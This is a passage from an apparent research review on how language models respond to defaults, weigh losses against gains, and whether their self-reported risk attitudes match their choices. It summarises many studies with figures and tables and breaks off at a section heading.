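Montero-Porras and colleagues tested whether defaults only settle choices in which a model has no strong preference by comparing defaults that conflicted with the model's usual answer with defaults that agreed with it. With the "pre-selected" wording, conflicting defaults had an average pull of 0.58 in the resource game and 0.50 in the contribution game, compared with 0.25 in both games for defaults that agreed.

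Part of this difference comes from measuring pull in probabilities instead of log-odds. The labels are also a problem. The researchers counted a default as agreeing if it was the most likely of the numbers they tested as defaults, but the model's most likely answer could have been a number they didn't test. For GPT-5.4 in the resource game, the "agreeing" default gained 95 percentage points, so its probability beforehand was at most 5%, too low for it to have been the model's usual answer.

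These results are weak evidence that conflict makes a default stronger, but better evidence that a default can move a model to a number it would rarely have chosen otherwise. However, a model that spreads its probability over 31 numbers may have no strong preference for any of them. When the researchers allowed only 0, 15 or 30 as answers, the defaults had less pull in both games. A choice between two lotteries has even fewer options, so 0.53 may overestimate the pull in the ticket test.

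### The same resource game with people

The researchers compared the models with people from an earlier experiment on the resource game. Without a default, people took 14.4 tokens on average in the first round. A default of 11 lowered the average to 12.9, which was 44% of the way to the default, and a default of 23 raised it to 19.8, or 63% of the way.

On average, the models moved 110% of the way to 11 (slightly past it) and 59% of the way to 23. So they followed the cooperative default much more than people did and the selfish one about as much. The effect on people faded in later rounds, after the default was gone. The models played only one round, so we don't know whether the effect on them would have faded too.

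### Accepting a basket of hidden prizes

Cherep and colleagues used a task in which accepting the default saves work. The model is given a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. It is told how many points each type is worth but not how many prizes of each type are in each basket. It can reveal cells for 2 points each before picking a basket, and it receives the value of the prizes inside.

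In half of the games, the model could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and play normally. The default was the basket with the most prizes, whatever those prizes were worth. Suppose one type of prize is worth 25 points and the other 5. A basket with four of the first and eight of the second has 12 prizes worth

4 × 25 + 8 × 5 = 140 points.

A basket with six prizes of the first kind and three of the second has only nine prizes, but they are worth 165 in total. The other basket would be the default, although this one is better. When all prizes are worth the same, the default is always the best basket.

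The first version of the study tested eight models, and *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) added six more, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. People chose the default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the same basket when there was no default. Most models were also close to 51% without a default, but with one, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini rose to 100% and GPT-5 Mini to 99%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people.

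Always accepting the default was a reasonable strategy. In the first version of the study, the four models that did this earned about 180 points on average, while people who saw the same defaults earned 175. Random choices earn 150, and the best possible strategy earns about 184. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 because it spent points revealing far too many cells. Anyone who knew how the experimenters had picked the default could sensibly have accepted it most of the time.

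Most models also accepted poor defaults about as readily as good ones, but the contents were still hidden when they accepted. People accepted fewer defaults overall, but they didn't distinguish between good and poor ones either. These acceptance rates may not carry over to a choice between two lotteries with stated odds, where a model would have all the information from the start.

Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start, unless the prompt contained examples of games that people had played. It could still choose the default basket later, and across all the prompts it ended up with that basket about as often as people did. An experimenter who offers a model a swap should therefore record its final choice as well as its first response.

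Random suggestions are better evidence that models defer too much. In another version of the task, the prompt recommended a basket picked at random and revealed one of its best cells for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and eight of the fourteen models took it significantly more often. With suggestions, most models earned less than people did.

None of these tasks tests omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) describes as judging harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. *CogBias* presents the bias as relevant whenever a model weighs acting against not acting, as in healthcare recommendations. In the basket task, the model had to call one function to accept the default and another to decline it, so neither option meant doing nothing. In the two games, it had to type a number either way.

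### Reasoning before choosing

Models took the default less often when they reasoned more. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default basket 99% of the time. With medium reasoning, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose it less often than people did. GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning as with minimal, and more than 100 times as much with medium.

The OpenAI models did not reason in the resource and contribution games, so those results may overstate how much the models follow defaults in normal use. In the basket task, a model that reasons for longer can reveal more cells and find a better basket. The effect of reasoning is harder to predict in the ticket test, where the two tickets have equal expected value. A model may work out that they are equal and keep the default, so reasoning could leave the default effect intact or even strengthen it.

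### Safer and riskier shares as the default

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used three of the 1988 questions: the choice between moderate-risk and high-risk shares, a choice between two college jobs, and one about a safety budget. A chatbot asked each of 1,100 people one of these questions after either a simple or a demanding conversation.

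The default affected the job and budget choices but not the investment. After the simple conversation, 73% of people chose the moderate-risk shares when there was no default, 74% when those shares were the default, and 78% when the high-risk shares were. (The published table has the choices for the high-risk default the wrong way round, which contradicts the effect size beside it.)

The researchers then asked models to answer as each participant, given a transcript of the conversation and details such as the person's age and sex. When the prompt said only that the model was a participant in a study, GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated the effect on job choice. The effect size implies that it predicted everyone would stay at their current college. In reality, 70% of people chose the more prestigious college when they already worked there, and 53% did when they worked at the other one. The temperature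 was zero, so the model could have produced this result even if it gave staying only a slightly higher probability than moving.

In the investment choice, GPT-4.1 showed no status quo effect with the plain prompt. But when it was instructed to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", with status quo bias named, nearly all its simulated participants kept the shares they had inherited. The majority choice therefore switched between the safer and riskier shares depending on which had been inherited. This shows only that GPT-4.1 can act out the bias on request. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 reproduced none of the effects found in people.

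The companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, includes a test that is closer to asking for GPT-4.1's own preference, because the model received the question alone, with no role, personal details or earlier conversation. The paper reports how often the model's answers matched people's choices, so we can infer much of what it chose.

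When the moderate-risk shares were the default, 15 of 58 people (25.9%) chose the high-risk shares after the simple conversation, and 10 of 51 (19.6%) did after the demanding one. GPT-4.1's answers matched people's choices at exactly these rates, as they would if it always chose the high-risk shares. It therefore seems to have switched away from the safer default every time.

With the role and conversation added, the match rates rose to 74.1% and 80.4%, exactly what GPT-4.1 would score by always choosing the moderate-risk shares. So the rest of the prompt seems to have reversed its choice, while the default made little or no difference. The choice probably reversed because GPT-4.1 was now predicting what a person would do, and it predicted that people would be cautious.

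This is the closest evidence on a model with a safe or risky default, and it suggests that a default can have little effect when one option has a clear advantage. Here the high-risk shares had a much larger average return, so these choices, like those of the 1988 students, are weak evidence of risk attitude. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) comes closer to measuring risk attitude by asking ChatGPT and Qwen for their own preferences between lotteries and sure amounts, but its questions don't make either option the default.

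### A model's own earlier choice

In the experiments by Roca and colleagues, people kept an option more often if they had chosen it themselves. Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see that answer. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. The model changed its mind 33% of the time when it saw the answer and 31% when it didn't.

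In another version of Cherep and colleagues' basket task, the suggestion came only after the person or model had picked a basket. People switched to the suggested basket 25% of the time. Many models switched between 42% and 77% of the time, so having already chosen did little to stop them from following a random suggestion. But o3 Mini switched only 7% of the time, although it had been more willing than people to take a suggestion when it came before the choice.

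An experimenter could separate these effects by letting a model choose a ticket in one message and offering a swap in the next, without recommending either ticket. If the model kept its ticket more often when it had chosen it than when a coin toss had assigned it, the model could be staying consistent with its earlier answer, or it could have preferred that ticket from the start. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would also need to compare how often the model keeps its chosen ticket with how often it picks the same ticket when asked again without seeing its first answer.

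## Whether language models weigh losses more than gains

Loss aversion can explain why a model sticks with a default only if the model is loss-averse, and most current models barely seem to be. They weigh losses almost the same as gains when choosing between gambles. When researchers asked several small models to price everyday objects, the models set a lower price for selling an object than for buying it. If models treat lottery tickets the same way, reference-dependent theory predicts that they will give up a default ticket for another with a small bonus.

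### Gambles with a possible loss

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) measured λ in nine post-trained models by offering them gambles with stakes between £0.20 and £12. They told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study and should select the option it would prefer. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, with a separate prompt for every choice. A third of the choices were between a guaranteed £0 and an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. The rest involved only gains or only losses. The prompts called the options A and B, which avoids the problem Ert and Erev found with asking people whether they would accept a gamble.

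To estimate λ, Marks and Vollberg assumed that a gain of *x* is worth *x*<sup>*a*</sup> and a loss of *x* is worth −λ*x*<sup>*b*</sup>, where exponents below 1 mean diminishing sensitivity. The probability of taking the gamble is then

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*[V(gamble) − V(sure)])),

where *s* is how reliably the model picks the option with the higher value. They looked for the values of λ, *a*, *b* and *s* that best fitted each model's choices in the gambles that could win or lose. If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is simply the win divided by the loss at the point where the model is indifferent.

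The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Because the exponents differ between models, λ alone doesn't show how much money makes up for a loss. The last column of the table therefore gives the win that would balance an even chance of losing £5, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model | λ | Win that balances a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.48 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.13 |
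| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.68 |

The lowest and highest figures come from models that chose erratically. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick took it 32% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 23% when it had the lower. No formula based on money fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. To take the gamble, the other seven models needed a win only 3% to 13% larger than the loss.

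Marks and Vollberg compare these results with a meta-analysis of 150 human studies, which put λ at 1.96. At that ratio, a person would need a win of almost £10. But the human figure is in dispute. *Mimicry without understanding* cites a second meta-analysis, of 17 studies, which put λ at 1.31. It also cites a reanalysis of the 150 studies, which found a λ of only 1.07 for gambles that had equal-sized gains and losses and weren't in an ordered list. Eldad Yechiam co-wrote both the reanalysis and *Mimicry without understanding*. So models may be much less loss-averse than people, or about the same.

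*Mimicry without understanding* also measured GPT-4o's λ, at 1.09, though the figure rose when the prompt included research reporting strong loss aversion. Even 1.09 may overstate GPT-4o's loss aversion, because the possible win was always $6 and the possible loss went up in steps of $1. By the study's formula, a model that always chose the option with the higher expected value would have a λ of 1.1 if it turned down an even chance of winning or losing $6, and 0.93 if it accepted. GPT-4o's figure could therefore reflect only how it chooses when the two options have the same expected value.

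Marks and Vollberg had the same problem in a second task, where models decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall. In three of the six conditions, the model refused all 184 trades in which the possible gain equalled the possible loss, and otherwise it nearly always followed expected value. Any λ slightly above 1 would fit those choices, so Marks and Vollberg did not interpret their estimates of λ.

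λ can also change with the way researchers ask. In a simpler fit to all the gambling choices, Kimi K2.5's λ was 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt, 1.18 when the model could see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the gambles were in one list. GPT-5 nano's stayed below 1.05 throughout.

The small stakes are a more serious limitation, because Fish and colleagues found that models tend to treat small lotteries as maths problems. A model that calculates expected values for a £12 gamble will have a λ near 1, but it might be more cautious about losing thousands of pounds.

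### How models say gains and losses would feel

The Kőszegi-Rabin model describes gains and losses as feelings, so one could also ask a language model how they would feel, as Marks and Vollberg did in a separate task. The prompt described a game in which the language model had a 50% chance of winning, or losing, a stated amount. The model rated how that outcome would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings are stated predictions, and Marks and Vollberg do not treat them as evidence that language models feel anything.

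When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as clearly more intense than equal losses. The fitted curves for Gemini 3 Flash give +48 for winning £5 and about −24 for losing it. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about +23 and −20. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses as more intense than gains below about £2 and less intense above that. A tenth model, a version of Llama 3.1 without post-training, also rated gains as more intense, so training models to be cheerful assistants is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have learned the pattern from human writing, which uses positive emotional words more often than negative ones.

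The asymmetry mostly disappeared when the two models tested further rated all the outcomes together. In the gambling task, GPT-5 nano then rated gains and losses equally, while Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. A choice between two lotteries also presents several outcomes together, which may be why the models' choices showed so little of the asymmetry found in their separate ratings. A model that chose according to its separate ratings would weigh gains more than losses, the opposite of loss aversion, and by the theory it should favor exchanging its default.

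### Selling for less than they would pay

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested for an endowment effect in small open models, using items such as a plain white mug, a notebook, an umbrella and a raffle ticket. In the selling version, they told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the buying version, the model did not own the item and gave the maximum it would pay.

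With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B also gave lower selling prices than buying prices, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

Tak and colleagues then tried to induce an emotion in Qwen3-4B, either by prompting it to act as though it felt that emotion or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it ran. In people, sadness can lower selling prices and raise buying prices, while disgust lowers both.

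| Condition | Selling price | Buying price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$2.99 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$1.64 |
| Sadness, by internal change | $5.21 | $9.95 | −$4.74 |
| Disgust, by internal change | $4.12 | $10.14 | −$6.02 |

Selling prices were below buying prices in every condition. Disgust induced through the prompt lowered both prices, as it does in people, but disgust induced internally raised the buying price.

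At least part of the gap between Qwen3-4B's selling and buying prices must come from something other than how it weighs losses. If loss aversion were the only cause, a seller would ask for λ times what the item was worth to them, and a buyer would pay that worth divided by λ. The ratio of the selling price to the buying price would then be λ², and 5.17/7.89 gives a λ of about 0.81, which would mean that the model weighs gains more than losses. But when Tak and colleagues offered the same model even chances of winning or losing between $5 and $14, its λ was close to 1.

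The original selling prompt may have implied that the seller wanted to get rid of the item. To check, Tak and colleagues wrote two more selling prompts. In one, the model was told that it had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it, and it set a price of $3.84. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, and the price was $4.13. Both prices were well below the buying price and also below the original selling price. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of one that serves their own interests.

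The wording of the question could explain the gap by itself. The selling prompt asked for a "MINIMUM" and the buying prompt for a "MAXIMUM", both in capitals. A model that estimated that mugs usually cost between $5 and $8 might give $5 as the minimum and $8 as the maximum. Asking the model whether it would swap the mug for $6, and $6 for the mug, would avoid this problem.

These prices are still the closest evidence on whether ownership makes a model value something more. If models treated lottery tickets the same way, telling a model it owned a ticket would make it more willing to give the ticket up. But the evidence is limited because the models were small and the averages combine the raffle ticket with household goods.

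### Describing outcomes as gains or losses

Another sign of a reference point is that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, people prefer saving 200 lives for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. But they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 lives to losing 400 for certain, although these are the same two options. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-3, which chose the gamble far more often when the options described people who would not be saved. At higher probabilities of success, it chose the gamble with either wording. GPT-3 is now only of historical interest, and its training data may have included the problem.

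Newer models' sensitivity to gains and losses varies with their training. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of risky options, in gain and loss versions. Switching between the versions had almost no effect on models trained in mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It strongly affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than it affected people. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to which option came first.

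Judging by the formula Ge and colleagues used, their loss version turned each prize into a payment of the same size, so the final outcomes changed too, unlike in Tversky and Kahneman's test. The formula counts a chooser as consistent if their choice reverses. Someone who always chose the safe option would get a very low score, while someone who took the safe option among gains and the gamble among losses, as prospect theory predicts, would get a perfect one. This may be why people looked so consistent. A low score for a conversational model could mean that it always preferred the safer option, and doesn't show that the model weighed losses more than gains. λ also has little effect on the choice when every outcome is a loss, because it multiplies the value of both options.

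A change of wording can have a large effect without mentioning gains or losses of money. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote by everyone alive. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if B gets less than half the votes. Models chose B 4.3% of the time when the wording began with the individual's own survival, and 68.8% of the time when it described what would happen to the group. B's share rose from zero to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

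Only the first wording states outright that the model will survive if it chooses A. In the second, the model has to infer this, although Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the safe option's safety obvious. The choice also involves other people's lives and has no stated probabilities, so it doesn't measure risk attitude. A similar problem could arise in the ticket test, where a sentence in the default passage that makes the safer ticket's guaranteed $4,000 more noticeable could affect the choice more than the default does.

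### Risk attitude without a default

In Marks and Vollberg's study, when there was no default and the gamble and the safe option had equal expected values, most models took the gamble on between 11% and 38% of trials. By the definition used here, those models were risk-averse. GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 57% of trials.

But their preference for safety was often weak. When the gamble had the higher expected value, five of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) chose it at least 94% of the time. Tak and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-4B. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble paid more on average. The two options' expected values always differed by at least 5%, so the results don't show how the model would choose if they were equal.

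Ge and colleagues also fitted curves to their models' choices. For GPT-5.1, the exponent on gains was 0.87 when the prompt stated the odds. Leaving aside the curve's separate adjustment for probabilities, that makes a 50% chance of £10 worth about £4.50 for certain. When the prompt listed past results and left the model to infer the odds, the exponent was 1.01, or almost exactly risk-neutral. These estimates can change greatly with the version of the formula used. People also had an exponent of 0.87 with stated odds, but another version put theirs at 0.04, which would be extreme risk aversion.

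Models can be much more cautious when they don't know the odds. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested almost always preferred an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls to one with an unknown mix. So a model might reject an ambiguous default of the kind Roca and colleagues gave students, even if it would keep a risky default with known odds.

Studies in which a model plays a person are less useful here. Song, Liu and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, 2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to answer as particular survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents had. This shows how cautiously the models predicted people would choose, which may differ from how the models themselves would choose.

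If a model chooses the riskier of two equal lotteries 11% of the time when neither is the default, making that lottery the default would have to raise the log-odds of choosing it by 2.1 to flip the model's preference. If the model already chooses it 38% of the time, an increase of only 0.5 would be needed.

### How strong a default should be when λ is near 1

Loss aversion of this size can have only a small effect, as the ticket test shows. Suppose the model holds ticket M, which pays nothing or $10,000, and can swap it for ticket K, which pays $4,000 or $6,000. The same balls pay the higher prize on both tickets. For a model that compares the tickets ball by ball, the swap is an even chance of gaining or losing $4,000, the same kind of gamble that Marks and Vollberg used to estimate λ.

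Now add a bonus of *b* dollars to both of K's prizes. If the value of money is linear, the model is indifferent when

4,000 + *b* = λ(4,000 − *b*), so *b* = 4,000 × (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

With a λ of 1.96, the model would give up M only for about $1,300 extra. For the seven models that chose more sensibly, wins had to be 1.03 to 1.13 times as large as losses. Using those ratios in place of λ, to allow for diminishing sensitivity, lowers the extra amount to about $50 to $235, or 1% to 5% of the ticket's expected value. This assumes that the ratios hold at these much higher stakes.

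A model that compared every prize with every other, as in the Kőszegi-Rabin model, would want the same bonus to give up K for M and nothing to give up M for K. (λ has a slightly different meaning in that model, because the money counts as well as the feeling of gain or loss. A λ of 2 there would appear as a ratio of 1.5 in a gamble. The bonus is the same once we allow for this.)

At λ = 1, the default should have no effect at all, even with diminishing sensitivity. Let N(M|K) be the average feeling of gain or loss from choosing M when K is the reference point. If equal gains and losses cancel out, N(K|M) = −N(M|K), and keeping either default gives an average of zero. M's advantage over K is then

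N(M|K) − 0 when K is the default, and 0 − N(K|M) = N(M|K) when M is.

The value of the money doesn't depend on the default either, so the model should make the same choice in both cases. In the £5 question, diminishing sensitivity flipped the choice only because λ was above 1.

But a model may keep its default in a high percentage of trials even if a small bonus would make it switch. The two tickets have the same expected value, so a very consistent model with a λ of 1.03 might keep its default almost every time, then switch almost every time for a bonus of $100. Keeping the default between equal lotteries, however often, therefore doesn't rule out loss aversion. The experimenter also needs to find out how large a bonus makes the model switch. If a model with a λ of 1.05 kept ticket M when K paid an extra $500 on every ball, loss aversion could account for only about $100 of that $500.

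None of these studies measured both λ and default pull in the same model, so the only evidence comes from comparing results across studies. GPT-4o mini always took the default basket in the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, yet its λ of 0.88 implies that it should prefer to give up a default. GPT-4o also always took the default, and its λ was about 1.09. This is weak evidence against loss aversion as the explanation for their behaviour in that task, because the default basket was often a sensible choice and GPT-4o mini's choices between gambles were too erratic to give a reliable λ. A better test would measure λ and the bonus needed to overcome a default in the same model, with similar prompts and with thousands of dollars at stake in both.

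## Whether a model's reports about itself match its choices

A model may say it prefers the safer lottery but not pick it when the choice has consequences, or call itself cautious but still recommend gambles. Researchers have found some agreement between what models report and what they do. Two Claude models read most about the topics they had said they liked, and models that rated themselves as willing to take risks gave riskier advice. But in small open models, researchers could change how a model described its risk-taking without changing the risks it took. Many individual answers also depended on which option came first, even when a model's overall ranking barely changed from one wording to the next.

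### Choosing a task and then doing it

The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, they chose between a short and a long version of the same job, such as putting 20 or 40 words into alphabetical order. They chose the short version more often for tedious jobs like alphabetizing than for creative ones like inventing metaphors, even when the two kinds of job required the same amount of text. In the other two experiments, they chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional tasks to start.

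More capable models chose more coherently. Among the questions, they had fewer cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A (the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67). Some of the cycles came from models that strongly favoured the first or second position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks. The latter could easily be chance with only 13 models left.

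The position effects were sometimes very large. Given two equally attractive professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B was about 257 times as likely to pick the first as the second. Having to do the chosen task didn't stop irrelevant features of the prompt from affecting the choice, so there is little reason to expect real consequences to remove the effect of a default.

These experiments didn't include a version in which the models only said which task they would prefer, so they can't show how far stated and revealed preferences differ. None of the tasks was a gamble either.

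### What models said they liked and where they went

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' reports with their choices more directly. Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times with each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, where it could read and answer letters. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

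In some sessions, rooms began to cost coins after the model had read four letters. The favourite room cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2 and the others 10. In other sessions, entering a room earned coins, with 2 for the favourite room, 20 for the criticism room and 10 for the others. These are the average numbers of letters that two of the models read per session:

| Model and condition | Favourite topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
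|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free to explore | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, rooms cost coins | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, rooms earn coins | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, free to explore | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, rooms cost coins | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, rooms earn coins | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

When no coins were involved, two of the three models chose in line with their stated preferences. The third, Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed almost no preference, and only 26% of the letters it read were about its favourite topics. Coin rewards drew both Sonnet models to the criticism room. Their stated interests may still have been real, since someone who likes philosophy may do a dull job for money. But the coins bought nothing, and the models sometimes misunderstood how the coins worked, so a preference for 20 coins over 2 is hard to interpret.

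Status quo bias may also affect these figures. A model could keep reading where it was but had to move to change rooms. Sonnet 4 went to its favourite room first in all ten free sessions, and Opus 4 did so in nine, so some of the extra letters they read there may reflect a tendency to stay put rather than interest in the topic. Starting the model in a different room each time, instead of in the hallway, would help to separate the two.

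### General principles and particular gambles

For risk, the closest comparison is between the general principles models endorse and the choices they make in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models to endorse one of two principles, such as risk neutrality or risk aversion, and then gave them specific choices. One choice was between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Another version of this choice added that most players had recently chosen the gamble.

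If a model favours a principle in 80% of the general questions but follows it in only 50% of the specific choices, the deviation is 30 percentage points. Across six sets of risk questions, the average deviation was 47 points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One set, in which GPT-4.1 deviated by 100 points, accounted for more than half of that difference. Without it, the averages were 36 and 28.

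These figures probably overstate how badly the models described themselves. A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either option when both are worth $50 on average, so its answer doesn't show whether it followed its principle. A model might also change its answer because of what other players did, without having misreported its attitude to risk. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

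*AI Revealed Preferences* makes the more basic objection that the specific choices Gu and colleagues call revealed preferences were hypothetical too. Their results are evidence that models apply general principles inconsistently, but they don't show what the models would do with real money.

The mismatch that Fish and colleagues found between surveys and lotteries has a similar complication. Their survey asked models to answer from their own preferences, but the lottery prompt began "Can I get your advice on something?" and offered the money to the user. A model could accept risks for itself and still choose safer options with someone else's money.

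Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in some models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and estimated the sure number at which each model switched. The tokens had no value outside the game. The prompt said the tokens would go to the model itself, to a person or to another AI.

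| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

A lower number means more caution. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would give up about a fifth of the gamble's expected value of 10 to spare a person the risk. This caution on a person's behalf could explain part of the mismatch that Fish and colleagues found in Claude models, but not all of it. In their career dilemmas, the models were also advising a user, and the survey answers did predict that advice. Fish and colleagues suggest that the Claude models' high survey scores reflect openness to new experiences, such as whitewater rafting, more than a taste for financial risk.

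The scores of 9.50 also matter for the ticket test. Mikaelson and colleagues treat a score of about 9.5 as risk-neutral. But the sure amounts were whole numbers, and a model gets this score by taking the gamble over 9 tokens and refusing it for 10. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to have chosen the safe option when both options had the same expected value. That is risk aversion by the definition used here, although lowering the sure amount by one token was enough to change the answer. The choice might reflect a real preference for safety or just a way of breaking ties, and a default could easily replace a tie-breaking rule.

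### Whether models know how they take risks

The best evidence that models' self-ratings are informative comes from the same survey. Fish and colleagues found that models recommended the riskier option in a dilemma about 5 percentage points more often for each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale. The pattern roughly held for five newer models and was stronger when models reasoned for longer. People's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred to receive, but not how risky their own written advice was.

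This doesn't mean that the models had examined themselves. When asked how likely it was to take a skydiving class, Grok 4.20 gave a 6 and described its personality as "drawn to exploration, discovery, and bold experiences". GPT-5.6 Terra gave a 3 while denying that it had personal preferences. If post-training gives one assistant an adventurous character and another a careful one, that character could shape both the survey answers and the advice. The survey would then help predict advice even if the model had no knowledge of its own dispositions.

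In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on risky choices could lead them to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance and showed that fine-tuning can also set the choices themselves quite precisely. But a default in a prompt doesn't retrain the model, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would notice that a default had changed its choice.

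*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, reports that models' descriptions of their personalities often fail to match their behaviour. One possible reason is that a questionnaire and a task are very different prompts, and may bring out different tendencies in the model.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether models' reports about themselves match their choices by making the same internal change while measuring each. They added patterns to the internal activity of four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, then measured the models' answers to two questionnaires, including the survey that Fish and colleagues used, and their choices in two games. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. In both, going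 further offers a larger reward but a greater risk of losing.

The source of the pattern largely determined what it changed:

- Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broad personality types, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests. They changed the choices in none of 40.
- Patterns built from the model's own choices in a game changed its choices in all 16 tests, but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.
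- Patterns built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" often changed both. However, only 32% of their effect on choices remained after the researchers removed features related to the wording, mainly cues about choosing larger quantities.

Combining a pattern that increased risky choices with one that reduced self-reported risk-taking, or the reverse, pushed a model's choices and reports in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

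This result is compatible with the survey result. Models with adventurous characters can both describe themselves as bold and give bold advice, even if researchers may be able to change one model's self-description alone. The models here were also much smaller, and a written recommendation may be closer to a questionnaire answer than to a move in a game. Nobody has shown that ordinary prompts separate reports from choices as cleanly as these internal changes did.

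Kocielnik and colleagues changed how much risk models took with little effect on their self-ratings, which limits what the follow-up question about general willingness to take risks can add to the ticket test. If a default made a model choose the riskier ticket but left its self-rating unchanged, the rating would be weak evidence that the model's risk attitude had stayed the same. The model's choices between new lotteries would be more informative.

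Even an accurate self-rating from 0 to 10 might be too simple, because a single number can't describe a risk attitude that depends heavily on the stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the expected value to avoid the smallest gamble and 24% to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% at $10 million.

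### How a ranking can hold while single answers flip

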